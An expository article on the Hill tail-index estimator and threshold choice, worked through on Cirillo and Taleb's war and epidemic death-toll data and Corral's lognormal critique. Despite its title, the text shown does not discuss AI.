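# The Hill Tail-Index Estimator and Power-Law Estimates of Catastrophic AI Harm

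## What a tail exponent is and how Hill's estimator computes it

The Hill estimator is a formula for measuring how fast the probability of very large events falls as their size grows. Bruce Hill published it in 1975, and it is now the most common estimator of its kind in extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers and insurers use to plan for floods and losses bigger than any they have seen. It helps estimate, from a list of past disasters and their sizes, how likely one far larger than any on the list is.

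We can't answer that by counting past events, because an event that has never happened has an observed frequency of zero. *A Survey of Hill's Estimator* (Vollmer, 2003) gives the example of Dutch sea dikes. The government specifies a flood probability of 1 in 10,000 for any given year, but no record of water levels covers 10,000 years. Statisticians instead measure how the largest recorded events become rarer as size increases, then extend that pattern beyond the record. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) did this with 95 wars between 1823 and 2003. He estimated a 43 percent chance of at least one war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War over 100 years, provided that the process producing wars stays the same. There are almost no recorded events of catastrophic harm from AI, so it helps to know first what the method needs when there is a record.

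### Power-law tails and their moments

Write X for the size of an event. Its survival function is P(X > x), the probability that an event exceeds size x. The tail is a power law if, for large x,

P(X > x) ≈ C · x^(−α)

where C is a constant and α, the tail exponent, is a positive number. Doubling the size then multiplies the probability by 2^(−α), and it does so everywhere in the tail. If α is 2, an event twice as large is a quarter as likely. If α is 0.5, it is still 71 percent as likely, so a smaller α means a heavier tail. Many papers report the tail parameter ξ = 1/α instead, and there the larger number means the heavier tail.

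The strict definition allows C to vary slowly with x, as a logarithm does. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, call any distribution of this type fat-tailed. "Heavy-tailed" is a broader term for any distribution whose tail falls off more slowly than every exponential. It includes the lognormal, which has no power-law tail and so no α to estimate.

The value of α settles which averages exist. Suppose the power law is exact above some threshold u. For events above u, the probability density is then α · u^α · x^(−α−1), and the expected value of X^p is the integral of

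α · u^α · x^(p−α−1)

from u to infinity. That integral is finite only when p is less than α. With p = 1, this means that there is no finite mean if α is 1 or below. With p = 2, there is no finite variance if α is 2 or below. When α is above 1, the events over the threshold have a mean size of u · α/(α − 1), which is 2u at α = 2 and already 11u at α = 1.1.

Any sample has a finite average, but if the true mean is infinite, that average never settles as the sample grows, because an occasional event is large enough to pull it up. The average can be almost as unstable when the tail is heavy but the mean is finite. Clauset imagines American heights following a power law with the real average of about 1.7 metres. In that case, 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. If you averaged these heights one person at a time, the result would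 stay low for a long time and then suddenly jump.

A death toll cannot exceed the world's population, so the true mean is finite whatever the estimate of α. Cirillo and Taleb therefore treat the infinite mean of epidemic deaths as only apparent. An estimate of α below 1 still means that the average of past tolls is a poor guide to future ones.

### The density exponent and an error of one

Many authors describe a power law by its probability density instead of its survival function. Differentiating x^(−α) gives a density proportional to x^(−(α+1)), so the density exponent is always one more than the tail exponent. Newman derives the same relation in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* by integrating the density. However, Newman and many others write α for the density exponent. Adamic's *Zipf, Power-laws, and Pareto*, a short tutorial on this confusion, adds a third exponent,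 ξ, which is the slope (ignoring its sign) of the line you get by plotting event size against rank on logarithmic axes.

Clauset's fit to interstate wars looks like this in each convention:

| Convention | In terms of α | Mean is infinite at | Interstate wars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail exponent | α | 1 or below | 0.53 |
| Tail parameter, or rank exponent | 1/α | 1 or above | 1.89 |
| Density exponent | α + 1 | 2 or below | 1.53 |

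Clauset prints the last of these, 1.53 ± 0.07 for wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, under the symbol α. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) print the same number with the same symbol in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*. A reader who takes it for a tail exponent will conclude that large wars have a finite mean of about 2.9 times the threshold, when the fitted tail has no finite mean. Because the printed figure is one more than the tail exponent, the misreading also divides the chance of exceeding x by x/u, where u is the threshold. The Second World War, with 16.6 million battle deaths, was about 2,350 times the threshold, so the misreading makes a war at least that large look about 2,350 times rarer than the fitted tail implies.

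Specialists can also confuse the tail exponent with the density exponent. Cirillo and Taleb define ξ correctly, but cite *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) as an example of literature in which α equals 1/ξ. That paper uses α for the density exponent, which equals 1 + 1/ξ. The error doesn't affect Cirillo and Taleb's own results, which they report as ξ. But a reader who applied α = 1/ξ to the density exponent would turn a ξ of 1.52 (infinite mean) into 0.60 (finite mean).

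If a paper is unclear about its convention, readers can usually identify it from the estimation formula. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman's formula begins with "1 +", and the term after the plus sign is Hill's estimate of α.

### Deriving the estimator

Suppose again that the power law is exact above u, and take an event that exceeds u. For any positive t, the chance that the natural logarithm of X/u exceeds t is

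P(X > u·e^t) / P(X > u) = e^(−αt)

This is the survival function of an exponential distribution with mean 1/α, so the log-ratio has a finite mean even if the original quantity does not. The average log-ratio of the k events above u therefore estimates ξ = 1/α, and its reciprocal estimates α. Maximum likelihood gives the same estimate of α. If the k log-ratios add up to S, their joint density is α^k · e^(−αS), which is largest at α = k/S.

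Nobody hands the analyst a threshold, so the usual formula takes one from the data. Sort the observations from largest to smallest and call them X(1), X(2) and so on; statisticians call these sorted values the order statistics. Use the k largest, with the next one down as the threshold:

ξ̂ = (1/k) · [ln(X(1)/X(k+1)) + ln(X(2)/X(k+1)) + … + ln(X(k)/X(k+1))]

and α̂ = 1/ξ̂, the hats marking estimates. Only ratios enter the formula, so it makes no difference whether the units are deaths or thousands of deaths.

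Vollmer's step-by-step reconstruction of Hill's paper shows why the exponential argument still holds when the threshold is drawn from the sample. By a theorem of Alfréd Rényi, the gaps between successive logged order statistics are independent, and the i-th gap, ln X(i) − ln X(i+1), multiplied by i, is exponential with mean 1/α. The first k of these scaled gaps add up to the sum in brackets above, which therefore has the same distribution, a gamma distribution with shape k, as it would with a threshold fixed in advance.

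*A simple general approach to inference about the tail of a distribution* (Hill, 1975) proposed a method more general than this formula. The method specifies a functional form only for the region beyond a cutoff and leaves the rest of the distribution open. It uses a conditional likelihood, the likelihood of the most extreme observations given that they lie in that region. This matters for disasters because there is little reason to think that small and enormous epidemics follow a single curve, and Hill's method doesn't require modeling the small ones.

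A frequentist estimates α by maximising the likelihood, which gives k/S. A Bayesian multiplies the likelihood by a prior for α. If the prior is proportional to 1/α, the posterior is a gamma distribution whose mean is also k/S.

To get from α̂ to the probability of a huge event, one more quantity is necessary, the constant C. *Asymptotics of the Hill-Weissman Estimator*, a set of course notes from the University of North Carolina, derives it from the same likelihood as (k/n) · u^α̂, where n is the number of events on the whole list. Substituting that into the power law gives

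P(X > x) ≈ (k/n) · (x/u)^(−α̂)

The first factor is the observed share of events above the threshold. The second is the extrapolation, and it depends entirely on α̂.

### The standard error

An exponential variable with mean 1/α has variance 1/α². The average of k of them has variance 1/(kα²), which makes the standard error of ξ̂ equal to ξ/√k and that of α̂ approximately α/√k. The relative error is thus about 1/√k, or 10 percent with 100 tail events and 32 percent with 10. The length of the full list matters only because a longer list usually has more tail events.

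This error applies when the tail is exactly a power law above the threshold. Most tails only approach a power law, and then the estimate can also be biased. *Regression estimator for the tail index* (Németh and Zempléni, 2018) states that for the estimator to converge to the true value as the sample size n grows, k must also grow while k/n shrinks to zero. A finite sample cannot satisfy this condition, and in practice the estimate changes with the choice of k.

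With very few tail events, α/√k is also too small as an estimate of the standard deviation of α̂, even for an exact power law. Vollmer derives the exact moments from the gamma distribution. The mean of α̂ is kα/(k − 1), so the estimator is biased upward, and its standard deviation is kα/((k − 1)√(k − 2)). At k = 7, the bias is 17 percent and the standard deviation is 0.52α, whereas α/√k gives 0.38α.

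The bias is toward overestimating α, which does more harm than underestimating it, as Gösgens, van Parys and Zwart (2026) point out in *Large and Moderate Deviations for Conservative Tail-Index Estimation*. If the estimate is (1 + θ)α, the extrapolated probability of an event of size x is too small by a factor of x^(θα), which grows without limit as x does. When the estimate is used to design dikes, underestimating α makes them higher than they need to be, while overestimating it leads to floods. They propose multiplying Hill's estimate by a number somewhat below one, accepting a known bias in exchange for a much smaller chance of overestimating α.

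### Seven epidemics by hand

Cirillo and Taleb list 72 epidemics and pandemics since 429 BC that killed more than 1,000 people each. By their average estimates the eighth largest is the smallpox epidemic in Mexico in 1520, with 6.5 million deaths. Taking that as the threshold leaves seven events above it:

| Event | Deaths (thousands) | Ratio to 6,500 | Natural log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Death | 137,500 | 21.15 | 3.05 |
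| Plague of Justinian | 62,500 | 9.62 | 2.26 |
| Spanish flu | 58,500 | 9.00 | 2.20 |
| HIV/AIDS | 30,000 | 4.62 | 1.53 |
| Third plague pandemic | 18,500 | 2.85 | 1.05 |
| Cocoliztli epidemic, 1545–1548 | 10,000 | 1.54 | 0.43 |
| Antonine Plague | 7,500 | 1.15 | 0.14 |

The logarithms add up to 10.66. Dividing by seven gives ξ̂ ≈ 1.52, so α̂ ≈ 0.66, with a standard error of 0.66/√7, or about 0.25.

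Cirillo and Taleb's formula gives a different estimate, a ξ̂ of 1.38 at k = 7, because it uses the k-th largest value as the threshold instead of the (k+1)-th. The last log-ratio is therefore always zero but still counts towards k. The two versions converge as k grows, and a gap of this size mainly reflects how imprecise an estimate from seven observations is.

The usual 95 percent interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from 0.17 to 1.14. The exact interval, calculated from the gamma distribution, runs from 0.26 to 1.22. Both lie well below 2, so if the tail is a power law, its variance is almost certainly infinite. Both include 1, so the seven epidemics do not settle whether the mean is infinite, though they suggest that it is. If the true α were exactly 1, the sum of log-ratios would be at least 10.66 about 9 percent of the time. The Bayesian calculation with the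 1/α prior gives a 91 percent probability that α is below 1. Neither figure accounts for errors in the death tolls, and estimates for the Black Death alone range from 75 to 200 million.

When estimating how likely a far larger event is, the width of the interval matters more than whether α is above or below 1. Consider an epidemic that kills more than 650 million people, a hundred times the threshold and nearly five times the toll of the Black Death. At α = 0.66, about 4.9 percent of the epidemics that pass the threshold would kill that many. Since 7 of the 72 listed epidemics passed the threshold, the chance is roughly 1 in 210 for any epidemic big enough to make the list. The 4.9 percent becomes 30 percent at the lower end of the exact interval and 0.4 percent at the upper end.

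## Choosing how many observations to use: the Hill plot and its instability

Hill's formula works for any k, and the choice of k = 7 for the epidemics was arbitrary. At k = 8, the tail also includes the smallpox epidemic in Mexico, and the threshold drops from 6.5 million deaths to 2.25 million, the toll of the cocoliztli epidemic of 1576. The estimate of α falls from 0.66 to 0.42.

Most of that fall comes from the lower threshold, which drops from 6.5 million to 2.25 million deaths because the list has no epidemic in between. The drop adds ln(6.5/2.25), or 1.06, to the log-ratio of every epidemic in the tail, so the sum of the log-ratios rises by 8 × 1.06, from 10.66 to 19.15. If the tail were an exact power law, a gap this large relative to the seven above it would have a probability of about 1.7 percent at any given k. With two dozen gaps to look through, finding one like it is weak evidence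 against a power law.

The same calculation on Cirillo and Taleb's average death tolls gives these results for six values of k:

| k | Threshold u (thousands) | α̂ | Standard error | Chance of exceeding 1,000u, given u | Chance that a listed epidemic kills over 650 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10,000 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 1.3% | 1 in 200 |
| 7 | 6,500 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 1.1% | 1 in 210 |
| 8 | 2,250 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 5.6% | 1 in 96 |
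| 14 | 1,000 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 3.6% | 1 in 115 |
| 21 | 364 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 5.2% | 1 in 84 |
| 24 | 200 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 7.2% | 1 in 65 |

The fifth column uses the power law in its conditional form:

P(X > R·u | X > u) = R^(−α)

With R = 1,000, increasing k from 7 to 8 raises the estimate about fivefold. These percentages only illustrate the formula's sensitivity, because 1,000 times the threshold at k = 5 is 10 billion deaths, more than the world's population.

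The estimates in the last column are all for the same event and include the share of epidemics above the threshold, k/72. They differ by a factor of about three. A lower threshold gives a smaller α but also starts the extrapolation further from the event, and the two effects partly cancel. The standard errors are large enough that these estimates don't contradict one another, but publishing only one row would omit a threefold uncertainty that comes from the choice of k alone.

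### Variance, bias and the best k

When k is small, the main problem is variance. The relative standard error is 38 percent at k = 7 and 20 percent at k = 24. A larger k reduces this error, but the power law usually holds only far out in the tail, so lowering the threshold brings in events that follow some other pattern. If the power law held exactly for every epidemic on the list, the best choice would be to use them all.

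The usual way to study this bias is to add a second term to the power law, as Peter Hall and Alan Welsh did in 1985:

P(X > x) ≈ C·x^(−α)·[1 + D·x^(−αr)]

Here r is positive, so the extra term fades as x grows, slowly if r is small. Averaging the log-ratios under this tail gives ξ̂ a relative bias of size b·(k/n)^r, where b depends on C, D and r. The mean squared relative error is then approximately

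1/k + b²·(k/n)^(2r)

The first term is the variance and the second is the squared bias. Their sum is smallest at

k* = [n^(2r) / (2r·b²)]^(1/(1+2r))

Belzile and Davison (2026) give an equivalent formula in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, which reviews more than 40 ways to choose k or the threshold. The formula is hard to use because r and b are unknown. For 72 epidemics with r = 1, the best k is 22 if b is 0.5, 14 if b is 1, and 7 if b is 3, a range that covers most of the table. Estimating r from the data requires another choice of k, and Belzile and Davison conclude that estimates of r are usually too noisy to be useful. They find it more stable to fix r in advance, even at a value that is probably wrong.

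Some bias remains even at the best k. When r = 1, the bias is about 0.7 standard errors, so a confidence interval built from α/√k alone is off-centre.

The consistency condition, that k grows while k/n shrinks to zero, doesn't determine k either. The rules k = √n, k = n^(2/3) and k = 100√n all satisfy it, but for 72 epidemics they give k values of 8, 17 and 849.

### Reading a Hill plot

Many analysts draw a Hill plot, a graph of the estimate at every k, and look for a flat stretch. The left side is jagged because each estimate there uses few observations. The right side tends to drift as bias grows. If there is a flat stretch between them, the analyst takes its height as the estimate.

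For the epidemics, α̂ is 2.17 at k = 2 and 1.03 at k = 3. It stays between 0.62 and 0.66 from k = 5 to k = 7, drops to 0.42, and then moves between 0.38 and 0.58 up to k = 24. An analyst could defend either 0.64, from the first short plateau, or 0.5, from the middle of the graph. The plot is more useful for judging whether ξ is above 1, the coarser question for which Cirillo and Taleb used theirs. By the formula used here, ξ is above 1 at every k from 4 to 24.

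Rounding causes some of the movement in α̂. Four epidemics have a recorded toll of exactly one million. As they enter the tail one by one, from k = 14 to k = 17, the sum of the log-ratios stays the same while k increases, so α̂ rises from 0.48 to 0.58 with no new information about the tail. Belzile and Davison suggest a likelihood that treats each rounded figure as an interval.

Flat stretches can also mislead, because the path of the Hill estimate can look level for a while by chance. Neighbouring estimates share almost all their data, and Belzile and Davison compare the path to a modified Brownian motion, a kind of continuous random walk.

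A "Hill horror plot", a name that goes back to the statistician Sidney Resnick, is one from which nobody can read the right value. The typical cause is a slowly varying factor multiplying the power law. *Flexible Extreme Value Inference and Hill Plots* (Jordanova and Stehlík, 2015) works through the tail P(X > x) = (1 + ln x)/x, for which the true ξ is 1. The average log-ratio above a threshold u is 1 + 1/(1 + ln u), which is 1.13 when 1 in 126 observations exceeds the threshold and still 1.07 when only 1 in 67,000 does. The curve therefore slopes towards 1 but never levels off there.

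### Simulations with a known exponent

A clear plateau at the wrong height is more dangerous than a horror plot, because nothing warns the reader that the estimate is wrong. The best-known examples come from stable distributions, a family whose shape stays the same when independent copies are added. Those with α below 2 have power-law tails, and the limiting case α = 2 is the normal distribution.

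Weron, in *Levy-stable distributions revisited*, simulated samples with known exponents and drew their Hill plots. With 10,000 observations and a true α of 1.8, the plot had a plateau at about 2.85 between k = 200 and k = 400, and estimates came close to 1.8 only for k below 50. With a true α of 1.95, the estimate read from the plot was 4.4 to 4.6, and no k gave the correct value. For α of 1.5 or less, the estimates were reasonable.

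An analyst who accepted the estimate of 2.85 would conclude that the variance is finite when it is infinite. They would also estimate that an event 100 times the threshold is about 126 times rarer than a power law with α = 1.8 implies. Weron was criticizing a series of finance papers that had rejected stable distributions because their estimated exponents were near 3.

For α = 1.8, even with a million observations, Weron got good estimates only when k was below about 0.04 percent of the sample. On a plot extending to 10 percent of the sample, the false plateau was still the obvious one to choose.

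Barunik and Vacha (2012), in *Monte Carlo-Based Tail Exponent Estimator*, repeated the exercise with 1,000 simulated series for each exponent and length, looking for values of k that put the estimate within 5 percent of the true α. In series of a million observations, those values ranged from 800 to 10,000 when α was 1.2, and from 200 to 800 when α was 1.8. So the right k depends on α, the quantity the analyst is trying to estimate. Their method avoids choosing a single k by comparing the data's Hill estimates over a range of k with those from simulated stable samples. This works only if the data follow a stable distribution, which is a strong assumption about disasters.

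The epidemic estimates are all well below 1.5, where these simulations showed little of this bias. That is somewhat reassuring, but the simulations used 10,000 observations from a stable distribution, while the epidemic data include only 72 epidemics and may not follow such a distribution.

### Better plots and automatic rules

Plotting k on a logarithmic axis is a simple improvement. In Weron's sample of 10,000, the useful values below 50 take up half a percent of an ordinary axis but 42 percent of a logarithmic one. *How to Make a Hill Plot* (Drees, de Haan and Resnick, 2000) shows that such a plot is more revealing than the standard one unless the data are exactly Pareto (an exact power law above a minimum). Averaging neighbouring estimates smooths the curve but can't remove a bias they all share. A quantile plot is also smoother, but de Sousa and Michailidis show one for 5,000 simulated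 observations that has no stable region to read α from.

Automatic rules choose k without relying on the analyst's visual judgment of the plot. Hill suggested raising k until a test rejects the exponential model for the log-ratios. The departure from a power law is usually gradual, so the test tends to reject too late and k ends up too large. Resampling methods estimate the mean squared error at each k, but they need their own starting values, and some versions can select as optimal a k of zero or a k larger than the sample size.

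Belzile and Davison compared the rules on rainfall in Padova, Italy, using 3,311 daily totals above 2 mm from the summers of 1878 to 2016. One rule, by Jon Danielsson and colleagues, automates the search for a plateau by accepting a k if at least 90 percent of the next several estimates of α lie within 0.3 of the current one. Applied to all the non-zero rainfall, it returned k = 54 and ξ̂ = 0.29. When Belzile and Davison restricted k to values below 1,000, it returned k = 20 and ξ̂ = 0.28, even though the first k was already well below that limit. In their main comparison it returned k = 7 and ξ̂ = 0.25. The exponent changed little here, but the epidemic table shows that a smaller change in k can have a large effect.

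Across all the rules based on Hill's estimator or close relatives, k ranged from 1 to 665, and the estimated 100-year rainfall (the daily total expected about once a century) ranged from 48 to 348 mm. The lowest estimate can't be right, since 45 days in those 139 summers had more than 48 mm of rain.

### Shifts, light tails and the generalized Pareto distribution

Changing the units does not affect Hill's estimate, but adding a constant to every observation does. The estimate of ξ is also always positive, even when the data have no power-law tail, because every log-ratio is positive. For 72 draws from an exponential distribution, whose true ξ is 0, the average Hill estimate at k = 7 is about a third, so an analyst would report a power law with α near 3.

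The generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) deals with both problems. It models the excess over the threshold, y = x − u, as

P(X − u > y | X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ is a scale parameter. For a large class of distributions this approximation improves as the threshold rises. ξ can be zero or negative, so a light tail can show up as one. Setting σ = ξu gives back the exact power law behind Hill's estimator. Leaving σ free is equivalent, when ξ is positive, to letting the data choose a shift.

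For the epidemics this makes a large difference. Cirillo and Taleb fitted a GPD to the 25 or so events above roughly 200,000 deaths, after a small adjustment for the limit set by world population, and got ξ = 1.62, or α = 0.62. Hill's estimator at nearly the same threshold gives ξ = 2.63 and α = 0.38. Their fitted σ has the same effect as adding 525,000 to every death toll, and recomputing Hill's estimate at k = 24 with that addition raises α̂ from 0.38 to 0.59. Under the GPD, the chance that a listed epidemic kills over 650 million is roughly 1 in 200, close to the Hill result at k = 7 and about a third of the Hill result at k = 24. These results suggest that the low values of α̂ further down the table are partly due to bias from medium-sized epidemics.

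The evidence for that is weak, however. The extra parameter raises the standard error of ξ̂ from ξ/√k to (1 + ξ)/√k, which here is 0.52. The 95 percent interval for ξ runs from 0.60 to 2.64 and includes every Hill estimate in the table.

*Estimating Tails of Probability Distributions* (Smith, 1987) found that an estimator based on the GPD often does better than Hill's. The Padova rainfall data also favor the GPD. GPD-based rules gave ξ values from 0.07 to 0.24, but their estimates of the 100-year rainfall all lay between 108 and 125 mm. Belzile and Davison argue that analysts should care more about whether such quantities are stable than whether ξ is. They also report that maximum likelihood fitting of the GPD gets worse once ξ reaches 0.5, though they consider values that high rare in applications. The epidemic estimates of ξ are at least three times that, so the GPD's good performance on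 rainfall may not carry over to epidemics.

Another option is to keep Hill's approach and estimate the shift directly. Aban and Meerschaert (2001), in *Shifted Hill's Estimator for Heavy Tails*, tested this on 1,000 samples of 20,000 observations from a stable distribution with a true ξ of 0.556. At k = 500, the ordinary estimator averaged 0.375 with a standard deviation of 0.019, and the shifted estimator averaged 0.592 with a standard deviation of 0.068. The shifted estimator therefore had much less bias but more than three times the spread. For smaller α the ordinary estimator did better.

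An upper limit on the data also causes error. *Inference about the tail of a Distribution* (Nuyts, 2010) adds a correction for such a limit. With a limit of 7.7 billion deaths, the world population in 2020, the correction lowers the k = 7 estimate from 0.66 to 0.62, a small change compared with the effect of adding the eighth epidemic.

### Testing the fit and comparing it with a lognormal

None of these estimators tests whether the tail is a power law. Goodness-of-fit methods are meant to, by choosing the threshold above which the fitted curve matches the data. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman's popular version picks the threshold that minimises the largest vertical distance between the observed and fitted distributions. According to Belzile and Davison, later work showed that this method tends to set the threshold too high and gives a larger mean squared error than Hill's estimator with a well-chosen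 k.

Other methods run a formal test at each threshold and keep the lowest threshold that passes. These tests reuse the same observations, so the usual corrections for multiple testing lose their guarantees. With few events, the tests also rarely reject any threshold, so passing is weak evidence that a threshold is suitable. Belzile and Davison conclude that, among all threshold-selection methods, "no approach is entirely satisfactory". In most data the body of the distribution turns into the tail gradually, so there is no correct threshold.

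Testing the power law against a specific alternative, usually the lognormal, is more informative. On logarithmic axes a power-law tail is a straight line, while a lognormal tail keeps getting steeper. If the logarithm of size has standard deviation s, the local exponent far out in the tail rises by about 2.3/s² with each tenfold increase in size. For s = 3 that is about 0.26, roughly one standard error of the epidemic estimate at k = 7, so a handful of extreme events is too few to detect the curvature. A likelihood-ratio test, which measures how much more probable the data are under one model than the other, can use more of the sample. A Hill estimate of α that keeps rising with the threshold is one sign of a lognormal, and Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, finds that pattern in the epidemic data.

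## Tail estimates for wars and pandemics

The 72 epidemics are too few to distinguish a power law from a lognormal, but the record of wars is longer. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) covers 565 conflicts from the past 2,000 years that each killed more than 3,000 people. To compare wars from different centuries, Cirillo and Taleb scaled each death toll in proportion to the 2015 world population of 7.2 billion. This raises the toll of the Second World War from 73 million to 228 million, and that of the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China from 13 million to 389 million.

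They did not use Hill's formula. They began with a plot of Pickands' estimator:

ξ̂ = (1/ln 2) · ln[(X(k) − X(2k)) / (X(2k) − X(4k))]

In an exact power law, X(k) is roughly proportional to k^(−ξ), so the ratio of the two gaps is 2^ξ and the formula gives ξ. Adding a constant to every toll does not change the estimate. Unlike Hill's formula, this one can give zero or a negative number when the tail is light. In the plot for the unscaled data, ξ appeared to be about 1.5.

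GPD fits gave consistent results. For rescaled tolls above 145,000 deaths, ξ was 1.59 with a standard error of 0.13, so α is about 0.63. For unscaled tolls above 25,000 deaths, ξ was 1.50 with a standard error of 0.12. Both estimates are at least four standard errors above 1, the value at which the mean becomes infinite. If the unscaled fit were exactly right, Hill's estimate of ξ at the same threshold would average about 2.1, which is higher than the fitted 1.50. The epidemic data show a gap in the same direction.

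The standard errors are small because the sample is large, with 331 of the 565 conflicts killing more than 25,000 people. That is 59 percent of the list, a large share to treat as the tail, since the theorem that justifies using the GPD concerns high thresholds. The fit did pass a goodness-of-fit test.

### From an infinite mean to a shadow mean

War deaths can't have an infinite mean, because no war can kill more than the world's population, H. The power law must therefore stop holding somewhere below H. The data can't show where, because the worst conflict on the list, China's Three Kingdoms wars, killed only about 19 percent of the people then alive.

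Cirillo and Taleb get around this by stretching the scale so that the limit moves to infinity. If Y is the toll and L the threshold, they define

Z = L − H · ln[(H − Y)/(H − L)]

Z equals L when Y equals L. As Y approaches H, the fraction inside the logarithm approaches zero and Z grows without limit. Tolls well below H change little. The Second World War's toll rises from 228 million to 232 million, and that of the Three Kingdoms wars from 1.35 billion to 1.5 billion. A war that killed 90 percent of humanity, or 6.5 billion people, would have a Z of 16.6 billion.

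Z has no upper bound, so a distribution with an infinite mean is a legitimate model for it. They call this the dual distribution and fit the GPD to it. Reversing the transformation turns every value of Z back into a toll below H:

Y = H − (H − L) · e^((L − Z)/H)

The average of Y over the fitted distribution of Z is finite. They call it the shadow mean, because the sample does not show it directly. With α = 1/ξ and c = ασ/H, it is

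E[Y] = L + (H − L) · e^c · c^α · Γ(1 − α, c)

where Γ(·,·) is the upper incomplete gamma function, a standard integral.

For wars above the threshold, the estimated shadow mean is 36.9 million deaths and the sample mean is 17.7 million, both scaled to the 2015 population. If the fitted tail is right, the average of past wars is about half the true mean.

The shadow mean estimate of 36.9 million is uncertain. The published ξ and σ give 30.5 million in this formula, and the paper does not explain the difference or give an interval for the estimate. With σ fixed, varying ξ across its 95 percent interval gives results from 15 million to 54 million, and the lower figure is below the sample mean.

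### The same method applied to pandemics

Cirillo and Taleb fit a GPD to epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths and estimate a ξ of 1.62. From this fit, they calculate a shadow mean of 20.1 million deaths for epidemics above the threshold, compared with a sample mean of 13.9 million.

By their own fit, the shadow mean should be much higher. They estimate the scale of the excesses over the threshold at 1.17 million deaths, and with that value the formula gives 57 million. Getting the published 20.1 million requires a scale of 0.21 million, which describes the whole list and already accounts for only 35 percent of epidemics passing the threshold. When they combine the 20.1 million with the smaller epidemics, they apply the 35 percent again and get an overall mean of 7 million instead of about 20 million.

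Even the corrected figure depends on the transformation. Corral's *Finite-size scaling versus dual random variables and shadow moments* (2020) points out that infinitely many other transformations also respect the population limit, and that each gives a different mean. With ξ and the scale held fixed, the dual distribution gives a mean of 57 million, a power law cut off sharply at 7.7 billion gives 39 million, and treating every epidemic above that limit as one that kills everyone gives 64 million.

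The uncertainty in ξ matters far more. If the scale stays the same, the shadow mean is about 3 million at ξ = 0.60 and about 275 million at ξ = 2.64, the ends of the 95 percent interval for ξ.

### What the robustness checks test

Many historical death tolls are little better than guesses. The figure for the An Lushan rebellion is based on a fall in the tax census, which may partly reflect a shortage of surveyors, and Cirillo and Taleb accept that the figure could be ten times too high. They therefore drew each war's toll at random between its lowest and highest estimates, and found that ξ hardly changed. This is probably because Hill's formula averages log-ratios, so doubling one of the 331 tolls adds only 0.69/331, or 0.002, to the average.

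The war study also includes a bootstrap, which draws new samples of the same size from the data with replacement. The bootstrap measures sampling error if the conflicts are independent draws from one distribution. Fewer than 0.5 percent of the 100,000 samples gave a ξ of 1 or less.

The checks on the pandemic data are weaker. Cirillo and Taleb made 10,000 copies of the list, varying each toll at random by up to 20 percent. The estimates of ξ stayed above 1 in every copy and had a standard deviation of 0.10. But in their table they list a range of 17 to 100 million deaths for the Spanish flu, which extends 71 percent either side of the value they used.

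They also removed between one and seven epidemics at random, and the estimated ξ again stayed above 1. The reduced samples share most of their data, and removing seven of 72 events should move an estimate by only about a third of its standard error, so this check understates the sampling error. The GPD fit's standard error, which does measure the full sampling error, is 0.52, five times the spread from the perturbed tolls. If the true ξ were 1, a normal approximation gives about a 12 percent chance of an estimate this high.

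A footnote in the pandemic paper acknowledges that with more data from the upper tail, the mean might turn out to be finite, though the variance would still be infinite. The paper still treats the mean as infinite because of the Hill plot and a second graph, which shows the largest death toll as a share of the running total. If the mean is finite, that share tends to zero as the sample grows. After 72 epidemics, the largest toll, from the Black Death, is still 39 percent of the total.

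All of these checks refit the same model to altered data. They can show that ξ is stable if the tail is a power law, but they do not test whether the tail is a power law.

### Corral's lognormal

Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, compared lognormal and power-law fits to data on 72 epidemics. A lognormal truncated below 1,000 deaths fitted all 72, with a goodness-of-fit p-value of 0.94. A pure power law fitted only the 43 largest, with α = 0.34 and a p-value at the 0.20 cutoff for acceptance.

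A likelihood-ratio test then compared the power law with the lognormal at each threshold. For the 21 largest epidemics, those with more than about 360,000 deaths, the lognormal did not fit significantly better. When the tail included more events, the test rejected the power law. The result for the 21 largest is weak support for a power law, because when Corral repeated the test on simulated lognormal samples, it also failed to reject the power law for the 23 largest events on average. In the same simulations, the largest event's share of the total stayed well above zero at 72 events, even though the lognormal has a finite mean.

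The fitted α also rises with the threshold, from 0.34 at 33,000 deaths to 0.45 at 360,000, and it exceeds 1 at the highest thresholds. A lognormal would produce this pattern. Corral takes the values above 1 as evidence against an extremely heavy tail, but they deserve little weight because Hill's formula gives an α̂ above 1 here only when three or fewer events remain above the threshold.

The rise in Hill's α̂ with the threshold is also consistent with a power-law tail. Cirillo and Taleb fitted a GPD, which has an extra scale parameter that makes α̂ rise before it levels off. Corral tested a pure power law, so his test rejects that model below 360,000 deaths but doesn't rule out the GPD.

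The choice between a lognormal and a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) matters little for moderate extrapolations. Corral's fitted lognormal gives a listed epidemic about a 1 in 270 chance of killing more than 650 million people, and the GPD gives roughly 1 in 200. At 7.7 billion deaths, the lognormal gives 1 in 2,700 and the GPD gives 1 in 900.

The lognormal also has a very large mean. For epidemics that have already killed a million people, Corral calculates an expected final toll of about 109 million, compared with an average of 21 million in the record. But the lognormal has no upper limit, and with the fitted parameters, more than half of that mean comes from epidemics with death tolls larger than the world's population.

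Missing data is a problem for both sides. The only epidemic on the list between 737 and 1485 is the Black Death, and Corral names ten omitted Spanish outbreaks with more than 10,000 deaths. Randomly deleting events can't correct for this, because the omissions aren't random. Corral got similar results using only the 50 epidemics between 1485 and 2000, which are spread more evenly over time.

Cirillo and Taleb do not appear to have replied to Corral directly. Two weeks after Corral posted a first, shorter comment in July 2020, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo repeated the claim that α is below 1 for pandemics in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020). They also argued that if deaths grow as e^(rt) and the rate r is exponentially distributed across epidemics, the tolls follow a power law. That is correct, but the same argument produces a lognormal if r is normally distributed.

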